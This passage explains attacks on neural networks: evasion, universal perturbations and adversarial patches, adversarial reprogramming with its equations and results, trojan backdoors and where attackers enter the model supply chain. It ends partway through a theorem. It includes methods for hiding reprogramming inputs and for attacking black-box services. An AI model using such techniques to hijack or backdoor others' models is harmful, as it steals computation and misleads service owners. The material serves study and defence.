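# Adversarial Reprogramming and Trojan Backdoors in Neural Networks, and How They Differ from Evasion Attacks

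## Three ways to attack a trained network

Adversarial reprogramming and trojan backdoors are attacks on neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Reprogramming makes someone else's trained network perform a task the attacker chooses. A backdoor is misbehaviour that an attacker plants in a network before its owner starts using it. Both are newer than the evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that a sound network gets it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace evasion to 1988 and its use against spam filters to 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to compute such alterations for neural networks. Backdoored image classifiers followed in 2017, and reprogramming in 2018.

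Suppose a company runs a photo-labelling service. Customers upload a photo, and a network on the company's server returns one of 1,000 labels, such as "banana", "ostrich" or "toaster". In an evasion attack, someone changes a photo of a banana too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labels it "toaster". In adversarial reprogramming, someone uses the network without permission for a different task, such as reading handwritten digits. They paste each digit into the middle of a specially computed frame, upload the result, and take "ostrich" to mean nine. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) warns that an attacker might similarly make a cloud photo service solve captchas, and use the answers to open spam accounts. In a backdoor attack, the attacker publishes a model that the company later downloads. The model labels photos well,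 except that it labels any photo with a small yellow square in the corner "toaster".

### Weights, loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. A colour image 299 pixels on a side, the size Elsayed's team used, is a list of 268,203 numbers. The network processes these numbers in layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard description: each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple non-linear function. A network can have millions of weights and constants, and people usually write θ for the whole collection and call it "the weights". The weights stay fixed after training, so the same photo gets the same probabilities every time.

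Training is the search for good weights. It needs photos with correct labels and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The best weights have the lowest total loss over all the training examples. Finding them exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training reduces the loss in small steps.

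The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this with other examples. The loss also depends on the image, so backpropagation can also compute $\nabla_x L$, the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for each pixel value. An attacker who has a copy of the trained network can use this gradient to change the image while holding the weights fixed.

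### Evasion, from one photo to all of them

An evasion attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the untargeted attack as a search for the worst change within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

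Here δ is the change to the photo, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so no value may change by more than ε. A targeted attack replaces y with the attacker's chosen label t and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. Lowering the loss on "toaster" pushes the photo towards that particular wrong answer, whereas raising the loss on "banana" only pushes it away from the right one.

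Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved this approximately in a single step. They computed the input gradient once, then raised or lowered each pixel value by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry, which gives $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photo.

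Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes can alter a network's output because their effects add up. For example, a weighted sum might combine 100,000 pixel values, using positive and negative weights of size 0.01. If every value moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000, which is 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about 0.02. The output can therefore be barely affected by noise but change greatly when someone aligns the changes with the weights. Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, but the argument is that they behave enough like them for the same method to work, and the success of the one-step attack is decent evidence for this.

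Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes many small steps and pulls the photo back inside the limit after each one. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that it kept ending at nearly the same loss. This suggests that a much worse change would be hard to find with gradient methods, though rare ones may exist. They also used the attack in a defence called adversarial training, which computes altered images during training and teaches the network their correct labels.

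All of this requires a fresh calculation for each photo. A universal perturbation avoids this because it is a single pattern that changes the label of most photos it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) set two conditions on the pattern v. Its size must stay below a limit ξ, and for a random photo x, the label of x + v must differ from the label of x with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the tolerated share of failures, not a change to a photo. To find a pattern, they started with no change and went through a set of photos one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photo's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and shrank the result back under the limit. They repeated this over the whole set until the pattern changed the labels of enough photos.

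They computed patterns from 10,000 photos, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale that reaches about 250. On 50,000 other photos, these patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures count all changed labels, whether or not the old label was right. A pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the labels on each of the other five. The attacker cannot choose the new labels. On GoogLeNet, most photos received one of a few dominant labels.

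An adversarial patch gives the attacker that choice, but it is visible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed unlimited changes to the pixels inside a small area and left the rest of the photo alone. They adjusted the patch by gradient descent to raise the average log-probability of a target label over many photos, with the patch at random positions, sizes and angles. Because of this averaging, the attacker can use the patch without knowing what else will be in the picture. When they photographed a banana on a table, the network VGG16 labelled it a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed "toaster" sticker beside the banana, the network labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into photos as a control, was much less effective than the computed patch. For the photo-labelling service, this means that an attacker can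 change a label by placing a sticker in the scene, without touching the file a customer uploads.

### Reprogramming and backdoors

A universal perturbation resembles a reprogramming attack because the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to every input, but the attacker's goal is different. In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker makes an unaltered network, the victim model, perform a new task instead of its original one by transforming the new task's inputs and reinterpreting the network's outputs. Typically, the transformation adds a single learned pattern, the adversarial program, to every input, and a label map translates the network's labels into answers to the new task. The stranger's frame is the adversarial program, and "ostrich means nine" is one line of the label map. The stranger does not need to know beforehand which digit is in a picture, whereas a targeted evasion attack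 starts from the answer the attacker wants.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch can look alike, since either may be a sticker on a road sign. A patch exploits flaws in a network that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to use whatever pattern gradient optimization produces. A backdoor attacker can instead choose a plain yellow Post-it note and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore class evasion inputs as bugs in non-malicious models.

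### Where an attacker can enter

The photo-labelling company's model had a history before the company ever ran it, and several people had their hands on it along the way.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This requires no contact with whoever trains the model. Developers of large models scrape much of their training data from the web, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace what they serve.

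An attacker can also interfere with training, which takes so much computing power that many users outsource it. In the case Gu and colleagues analyse, the user sends a trainer the network's design and the training data, gets weights back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on photos the user held back. A dishonest trainer can make any change that passes this check, such as adding training examples, changing the training algorithm's settings, or setting some of the weights by hand. Attackers can also tamper with the training software.

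Developers then publish the model, and users download it. Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosts more than 2 million models with a total of 1.7 billion unique downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Many of these downloads are of versions that intermediaries have compressed, adapted or repackaged. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, produces successive generations of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced one IBM language model to 146 derivatives in a family tree five generations deep. The most downloaded model in its data was a detector of explicit images, which is similar to the imaginary photo labeller. Checking a model's origins is also getting harder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed,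 available training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. These figures show that many users depend on weights that strangers produced from data outsiders can't inspect, though they don't measure how many published models carry a backdoor.

The company may fine-tune the downloaded model on its own customers' photos. Poisoned examples can get in at this point too, and a backdoor already in the weights can survive the extra training. Finally, the company deploys the model behind a public interface, where anyone can send an input and read the output. Evasion and reprogramming happen at this stage, and neither requires the attacker to have interfered with an earlier one. A backdoor attack requires someone to plant the behaviour before deployment and someone to get the trigger into an input afterwards.

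How much an attacker can do at the public interface depends on what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can therefore compute the input gradient. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the system's design, and use "gray-box" for the range between. White-box access does not include control over the model, so someone who can read every weight of the photo service's model still cannot change the copy on the server.

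Black-box attackers can work without direct access to the gradient. If the service returns probabilities, they can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different versions of a photo and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and try the result on the real service.

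Black-box access may protect a company less than it seems to if the company downloaded its model from a public source. An attacker who works out which public model the photo service started from can download the same file, compute input gradients on it, and prepare an attack before using the service's public interface. If the company has fine-tuned its copy, those gradients are only approximate, so the attack is less certain to work but still possible.

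## How an adversarial program is made

Elsayed and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access to the victim model but no control over it, so the attacker could choose only which images to send in and how to interpret the labels that came out. The victim models were six networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. The team took the weights from a public library, as a real attacker might.

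### Translating the task in and out

Call the victim model f. It takes a large photo x and returns an ImageNet label f(x). The attacker wants a different function g, which takes a small picture $\tilde{x}$ and returns, say, the digit in it. An input transformation $h_f$ turns the small picture into an image of the size that f accepts, and a label map $h_g$ turns f's label into an answer to the new task. The attacker wants the whole chain to behave like g:

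$$h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x}))) = g(\tilde{x})$$

Any consistent pair of translations would do, and Elsayed and colleagues chose about the simplest. Their $h_f$ puts the small picture in the middle of a frame, using the same frame every time. Their $h_g$ is a list that someone writes down before the search begins. It can pair each answer with one ImageNet label or with several. The attacker therefore has to learn only the frame, which is the adversarial program:

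$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

W is an array of n × n × 3 adjustable numbers, one for each colour value in an image n pixels wide. It is separate from the network's weights, which stay fixed. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the mask sets the middle of W to 0. The function tanh then maps every number to between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values these networks expect, so P contains valid pixel values whatever values W takes during the search.

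Since tanh of 0 is 0, the program adds nothing in the middle. The image that the attacker sends is

$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + P$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the small picture surrounded by zeros. The mask is optional, and the team used it mainly to make the results easier to look at. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post from July 2018 that repeated the attack on a smaller network called ResNet-18, tried enlarging the digits instead of framing them. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 96.8% to 97.9%.

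### Learning the frame

To find a good frame, the attacker needs a set of small pictures with known answers. The search looks for the W that minimises

$$-\log p\big(h_g(y) \mid X_{adv}\big) + \lambda \|W\|_F^2$$

averaged over those pictures. Here y is the correct answer for a picture, and the formula reads the label map backwards, so $h_g(y)$ is the ImageNet label that stands for y. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for that label. The second adds up the squares of all the entries of W and multiplies the total by a small number λ, which was 0.01 or 0.05 in the main experiments. This penalty discourages extreme values. Its purpose is to reduce overfitting, where a program works on the pictures used in the search but fails on new ones.

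At each step of the search, the attacker frames a batch of small pictures, runs them through the network, and computes the input gradient. If L is the first term of the formula, the chain rule turns this into a gradient for each unmasked entry of W:

$$(1-\tanh^2 W_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_i} + 2\lambda W_i$$

The attacker moves W a short way in the opposite direction and repeats. Elsayed and colleagues used Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately, and shrank the steps over time. For the handwritten digits, they took 60,000 steps, each using 400 images, for a total of 24 million passes through the network.

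Here the target label depends on the picture in the middle, whereas the "toaster" patch had the same target for every photo. With ten equally common answers, a frame that pushed the network towards one label whatever the picture would be right only a tenth of the time. A successful frame has to change how the network responds to the centre, which is possible only because the network is non-linear.

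After the search, the victim model does nearly all the computation. The attacker stores the frame and the list of labels, adds the frame to each new picture, sends the result to the model, and looks up the returned label in the list.

### Counting squares with a photo classifier

The first new task was counting squares. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black borders, each 9 pixels wide and placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. Elsayed and colleagues put each picture in the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel image, where it took up about 1.4% of the area. The frame filled the other 88,105 pixels, each with three colour values, so the attacker had 264,315 numbers to adjust.

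The label map assigned the first ten ImageNet labels, which have nothing to do with counting, to the numbers one to ten in order. "Tench" (a freshwater fish) meant one square, "white shark" three, "tiger shark" four and "ostrich" ten.

For a picture with three squares, the attacker wants the network to output "white shark", the label that stands for three. If the network initially spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 labels, "white shark" would get 0.1% and the loss would be about 6.9. The search changes the frame to raise that probability. The same frame also has to favour "tiger shark" for a picture with four squares, so each step is a compromise among all the pictures in the batch. After the search, the attacker puts the frame around a new picture and reads the output "white shark" as three.

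The team trained a separate program for each of the six networks and tested it on 100,000 randomly generated pictures. The networks counted the squares correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time. This is impressive for a photo classifier, but it's weak evidence that the programs would work on unfamiliar pictures, because most of the test pictures had probably come up during training. One to ten identical squares on 16 positions can make only 58,650 different pictures, and training each program used at least 4.8 million pictures, counting repeats.

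### Handwritten digits and small photos

The second task does not have this problem. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with separate training and test sets. Elsayed and colleagues framed the 28-by-28-pixel digits and again used the first ten ImageNet labels. The six networks scored between 95.0% and 97.5% on digits that the search had not used. Each network's score was within 0.6 percentage points of its score on the training digits, so the programs had not simply memorised those digits.

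The third task, classifying CIFAR-10 images, was harder. These are small colour photos of ten kinds of things, including airplanes, birds and trucks. After searches of 300,000 steps, the networks scored between 58.6% and 69.1%, while guessing would score 10%. The team compared this to the accuracy of a typical fully connected network, a design with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. They could not tell whether much better frames exist that the search failed to find.

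The table gives each reprogrammed network's percent accuracy on test pictures. It also includes two tests in which the team scrambled the pixels.

| Victim model | Counting squares | MNIST | Scrambled MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 | 55.78 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 | 56.18 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 | 55.07 |
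| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 | 56.24 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 | 56.12 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 | 56.14 |

CIFAR-10 is an awkward test of reprogramming because its categories overlap with ImageNet's. The blog post *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* exploited this overlap by running CIFAR-10 photos through ResNet-18 without any program and assigning each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the CIFAR-10 category that most often received it. With this label map, the reprogrammed network scored 67.6%, compared with 61.8% for ten arbitrary labels, and needed less than half as much training. But when the network labels a truck "trailer truck" and the attacker reads this as "truck", the task is hardly new, so the digits and squares are cleaner evidence of reprogramming.

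The same author tried a digit program made for ResNet-18 on other networks, and it failed. AlexNet, an older design, labelled almost every framed digit "jigsaw puzzle", and two larger ResNets did much the same. ResNet-18 also labelled a phone photo of a framed digit "jigsaw puzzle". Unlike the toaster sticker, this program had not been prepared for changes of position, size and angle. These informal tests of one program suggest that an attacker needs the victim model, or something very close to it, to compute the frame this way. Keeping the weights secret is still not a complete defence, since later researchers reprogrammed networks using queries alone, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) recounts.

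### Is it just transfer learning?

Engineers routinely reuse a network trained on one task for another, which is called transfer learning. They either change its weights or train a simple new classifier on the features it computes. This often works because different image tasks need similar features. For example, the early layers of image networks tend to learn similar detectors for edges and stripes, whatever photos they were trained on.

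An attacker who reprograms a network cannot touch its weights, but the arithmetic of the first layer brings the two methods closer than they look. If the first layer multiplies its input by weights A and adds constants b, then

$$A(\tilde{X}+P)+b = A\tilde{X}+(AP+b)$$

Adding the program therefore has the same effect as changing the first layer's constants. The six victim models are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights and constants at every position in the image. A program can vary by position, so it effectively gives the attacker constants that the network's design does not include. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks can often learn a task well even when training can adjust them in only a few directions.

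Reprogramming may be a restricted kind of transfer learning, in which the network recognises digits with the edge and shape detectors it learned from photos. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits. Every digit has to be scrambled the same way, because otherwise little except overall brightness would distinguish a 3 from an 8. A scrambled digit looks like random specks. It contains the same information as the original, but has no strokes or curves for a shape detector to find.

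Accuracy should have fallen sharply if the programs relied on such detectors, but the six networks scored between 96.8% and 97.2% on scrambled digits, and four did better on them than on normal digits. This is strong evidence that the new task's pictures need not resemble the photos the network learned from. In 2018 the team concluded that transferring knowledge between the two kinds of data does not explain reprogramming.

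Elsayed and colleagues later softened this claim. For the version published at a 2019 conference, they also scrambled the CIFAR-10 photos, and wrote that transfer "does not completely explain" the attack. Accuracy fell by 2 to 13 percentage points, to between 55% and 56% for all six networks. The networks that had done best on normal photos generally lost the most, which suggests that their advantage came from using the layout of the picture. The comparison is a little uneven because the team tuned the search settings separately for the scrambled photos. Still, the more modest claim seems right, because digits are easy enough that a program can do without visual features, while harder pictures benefit from them.

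Training matters in some way even when the pictures look nothing like photos. With random weights, five of the same six designs scored below 50% on normal MNIST digits.

### Why adversarial training did not help

Adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of deliberately altered photos, was already one of the main defences against evasion. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3, which then scored 97.52% on MNIST, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version.

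They suggest three reasons. First, the attacker wants to give the network a new function, whereas the defence guards against particular mistakes. Second, adversarial training prepares a network for small alterations, but a program can set the pixels of its frame to any value. Third, the defence may be specific to the original data. Training a network to label altered photos of bananas correctly does not prepare it for framed digits.

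The third reason seems the strongest, because a framed digit has no correct ImageNet label that the defence could have taught the network to keep. However, the team did not test the reasons separately, and the result covers one network and one task. The search for the defended network also ran longer, for 100,000 steps instead of 60,000, and used a lighter penalty, so the defence may have made the program somewhat harder to find without making it less accurate.

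### Smaller, fainter and hidden programs

A digit inside a large frame of coloured noise is easy to spot. Reprogramming does not require the image to look ordinary, since the attacker usually uploads it, but a service might check its uploads. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested how far they could shrink or disguise a program that made Inception V3 classify MNIST digits.

The first experiment limited the number of pixels in the program. A program covering 55% of the image gave 96% accuracy, one covering 24% gave 95%, and one covering 5% still gave 83%. Most of the frame is therefore unnecessary for this task.

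They then made the program faint, by limiting how far it could move any pixel value, and finally hid the digit as well. For the hidden version they scattered the digit's pixels across the whole image and let the program fill the remaining positions:

$$P_X = \alpha \tanh\big(\mathrm{shuffle}(\tilde{X}) + W \odot \mathrm{shuffle}(M)\big)$$

$$X_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}(X_{photo} + P_X)$$

The shuffle rearranges the pixels in the same way every time, and it also rearranges the mask so that the mask still marks the digit's pixels. The number α scales down the digit and the program together. The attacker adds the result to an ordinary photo and clips any values outside the permitted range. The service receives an image that looks like that photo with slight noise.

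When changes were limited to between 3% and 10%, the faint and hidden programs reached accuracies between 77% and 96%. Hiding the attack reduces accuracy somewhat, but even the lowest result is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The team used a simple shuffle and a randomly chosen photo, and expected better choices to make the attack harder to detect.

These results complicate the second explanation for the failure of adversarial training. If a faint program can work, the attack does not need large changes. But the team tested faint programs only on the ordinary Inception V3, and a network trained to resist small changes might have stopped them.

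The hidden version uses the same background photo for every digit, so an attacker who classifies 10,000 digits sends 10,000 nearly identical photos. A single upload would probably look normal, but an operator who compared several might notice the repetition.

### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Elsayed and colleagues describe reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing, in which someone gets another person's system to do unintended work. The term originally meant exploiting the rules of network communication to make other people's computers solve a problem.

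In a 2001 demonstration, one computer sent web servers on three continents messages that each contained a possible solution to a logic puzzle. Internet messages carry a checksum, a number that the recipient compares with a sum of the contents to detect errors. The sender set each checksum to match only if the proposed solution was correct. Servers discarded the messages that failed this check and replied to the others, usually with something like "page not found", so every reply marked a correct solution. The servers did part of the calculation by following the standard rules, without anyone breaking into them.

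It was a very inefficient way to compute, because sending a message took far more work than checking a solution directly. A reprogrammed network does much more computation per request, since it runs each image through all its layers, but finding the program takes a lot of computation. Stealing computation this way makes little sense for MNIST, because anyone with the labelled digits and enough computing power for 24 million passes through a large network could have trained their own digit reader. The attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker used the program heavily, or wanted something from the victim model that they could not easily build.

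The other comparison is with "weird machines", a term from software security. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) explains the term through attacks on ordinary programs. In the classic case, a program copies an input into a space in memory that is too small for it. The excess overwrites the address of the code to run next, so whoever wrote the input can choose what runs. Attackers first used this to run their own code. Later they learned to send only data, arranged so that it chained together pieces of code already in the target. These pieces act as the instructions of an unintended computer inside the target, the weird machine, and the input is its program. Bratus and colleagues regard a working attack as proof that the system can perform computations its designers assumed it could not.

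Adversarial reprogramming resembles a classic software attack fairly closely. The attacker uses crafted input to make the network's existing layers perform a new task, such as making a photo classifier count. But the classic attack depends on a bug, such as a missing length check, whereas a reprogrammed network carries out exactly the arithmetic its owner installed. The attacker also gains no control over the computer that runs the network because, as Elsayed and colleagues note, everything stays inside the neural network.

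### The harms foreseen in 2018

Elsayed and colleagues saw theft of computing power as the most direct harm, and gave the example of a photo service made to solve captchas. They considered it more serious that an attacker might use a service for a task its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They also mentioned that AI assistants could be turned into spies or spam bots.

Their experiments demonstrated none of these harms. Getting a network to read digits is very different from hijacking an assistant, and the team left the extension to sound, video and text for future research. They thought reprogramming would likely work across such different kinds of data, because the scrambled digits had shown that the new inputs need not resemble the old ones.

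They were especially interested in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Some of these can in principle perform any computation. An attacker would need inputs that trigger a few basic operations, such as adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and moving to a different part of the input when the counter reaches zero. The attacker could then combine these operations into a program for any task. In 2018 this was a theoretical argument, and the team had not found inputs for any of the operations.

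They were more confident that the image attack was easy. In a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Shepherd quotes their reply to reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease". The team did not release its code, but Shepherd found several implementations by other people on GitHub.

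## Why some networks can be reprogrammed and others cannot

An attacker cannot reprogram a purely linear model, however long the search for a program. Elsayed and colleagues gave the argument. Suppose a model adds up its weighted inputs and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Split the input into the small picture $\tilde{x}$ and the program θ, and split the weights v to match:

$$v_{\tilde{x}}^\top \tilde{x} + v_\theta^\top \theta$$

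The second term is the same for every picture, so the program only shifts the model's bias, which sets the threshold that the picture's own total has to pass. If the weights on the picture happen to give threes higher totals than eights, the attacker can move the threshold between the two groups, but otherwise no program will help. With more than two labels, the program can shift the boundary between any two labels but not rotate it.

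A network escapes this limit when the picture and the program meet inside a non-linear function. The usual one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a tiny network with one picture pixel x and one program pixel q:

$$N(x,q) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+q)$$

The attacker wants a positive output for x = 1 and a negative one for x = −1. With q = 0, the output for x = 1 is 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, and the output for x = −1 is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. Because the outputs are equal, no shift of the output threshold could separate the two inputs. With q = −2, the last ReLU receives −1 for x = 1 and −3 for x = −1. It outputs zero in both cases, so the network returns 1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. The program has switched off one of the three neurons for every x up to 2, and over that range the network now computes x instead of −|x|.

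### One change that suits every picture

Nearly all networks are non-linear, but some still resist reprogramming. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, looked for the reason in the input gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on picture i with respect to the program's pixels, and let g be the average of these gradients over all n pictures. If the loss were a straight-line function of the program δ, it would be

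$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \sum_j \delta_j g_j$$

Each program pixel $\delta_j$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and each affects its own term only. The attacker therefore does best by setting $\delta_j$ to −1 where $g_j$ is positive and to 1 where it is negative. The best program is $-\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and it lowers the loss by

$$\sum_j |g_j| = \|g\|_1$$

This is the one-step evasion attack with the sign reversed and the gradient averaged over many pictures. The averaging makes reprogramming hard because if a pixel should be brighter for one picture and darker for another, the two gradient entries for that pixel cancel, and changing it helps little.

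The formula works on the tiny network above. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-yN})$, where y is the wanted sign, the slope at q = 0 is about 1.46 for x = 1 and zero for x = −1. The average is 0.73, so the formula gives q = −1, which separates the two inputs. The loss falls by 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.73 because the loss is curved. In a deep network, where a program can use the full range of pixel values, the straight-line approximation could be much less accurate.

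To measure how far the pictures agree, Zheng and colleagues define the gradient alignment

$$r = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_1}$$

This is the share of the gradients' total size that survives the averaging, and it lies between 0 and 1.

A linear model shows what r = 0 means. With two answers, y = 1 and y = −1, the gradient for picture i is $-y_i(1-p_i)v_\theta$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. All the gradients lie along one line, with those of the two classes pointing in opposite directions. If the classes are equally common and the model gives the correct answer the same average probability in both, the gradients cancel and r is 0. The loss of a linear model is convex in the program, so when the gradient is zero, no program of any size can lower the loss.

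At the other extreme, r is 1 only if no two gradients have opposite signs on any pixel. Orthogonal gradients are not enough, although Zheng and colleagues remark that they are. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), works because the two gradients are nonzero on different pixels. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0) and r is only 0.5. For n independent random gradients with normally distributed entries, r is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ however many pixels there are, or 0.14 for 50 pictures. So large images don't by themselves align the gradients, although the paper suggests they do. They may still help because every extra program pixel adds a term to $\|g\|_1$, provided the terms don't shrink as the image grows.

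### Fourteen attempts

Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on fourteen combinations of a victim model and a new task. They used three network designs: AlexNet, the more modern EfficientNet, and CWNet, a small network with four convolutional layers. Some victims were trained on ImageNet photos, some on MNIST digits, and some on handwritten Chinese digits, while others had random weights. They kept only ten output labels for each victim, so guessing would score about 10%. They computed each program from 5,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others.

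The researchers tried to reprogram CWNet, a network trained to recognize Chinese digits, to recognize MNIST's Arabic digits. The task looked easy because both sets involve digit recognition with ten possible answers, but the reprogrammed network scored 19.1% despite repeated tuning. This surprising result prompted the work. The table gives all the results for AlexNet and CWNet, in percent.

| Network | Trained on | New task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
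|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| AlexNet | nothing | MNIST | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | nothing | Chinese digits | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
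| CWNet | MNIST | Chinese digits | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| CWNet | Chinese digits | MNIST | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |

Similarity between the old and new tasks did not determine whether reprogramming worked. Without a program, the ImageNet version of AlexNet gave the intended label to 2.5% of the Chinese digits, which is worse than guessing. With the program, it reached 97.2%. Program size mattered somewhat. On MNIST, this network scored 76.5% when the whole framed image was 64 pixels wide and 90.1% when it was 224.

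Across the fourteen tasks, alignment after reprogramming correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98), but alignment before reprogramming did not correlate significantly. The main exceptions were the two networks trained on Chinese digits, which started with the highest alignment, over 92%, but were among those where reprogramming failed. A likely reason is that these networks at first gave nearly every framed digit the same label. The same change to the program would then move most pictures away from that label, which makes alignment high, but this alignment disappears once the program has moved them.

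Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that a measure that correlates with success only after reprogramming cannot predict it, and that this correlation is unsurprising. They are right, and the definition of r strengthens their point. A picture that the network labels correctly with near certainty has a gradient close to zero. Once a program works, a few difficult pictures contribute most of the average, so the gradients cancel less and r tends to rise. If only one picture has a nonzero gradient, r is exactly 1. The correlation of 0.98 may therefore be partly a result of success rather than its cause.

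The AlexNet rows are more informative because the design is the same and only the training differs. The network scored 90.1% on MNIST after learning ImageNet but 21.8% after learning Chinese digits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, which leaves a program little computation to reuse. This is plausible, but the two versions also originally learned different numbers of labels, and the team says it did not isolate that effect.

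### Networks with random weights

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six networks with random weights to classify MNIST digits. Five scored between 10% and 45%, but ResNet V2 50 reached 93%. The low scores are what we would expect if a program depends on the richness of what a network has learned, but the ResNet score is not. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the other five failed for a mundane reason, such as badly scaled weights. As with CIFAR-10, they could not rule out that good programs existed and the search had missed them.

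Englert and Lazić proved that good programs do exist for some random networks. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of k neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x)$$

The first-layer weights $w_j$ are random, and each second-layer weight $a_j$ is randomly positive or negative. The sign of N determines the predicted class. The new task is a simplified version of telling two digits apart. One class consists of noisy copies of a black-and-white pattern φ, and the other of noisy copies of its negative. The noise flips each pixel with a probability just under one half, so a single pixel is very weak evidence of the class.

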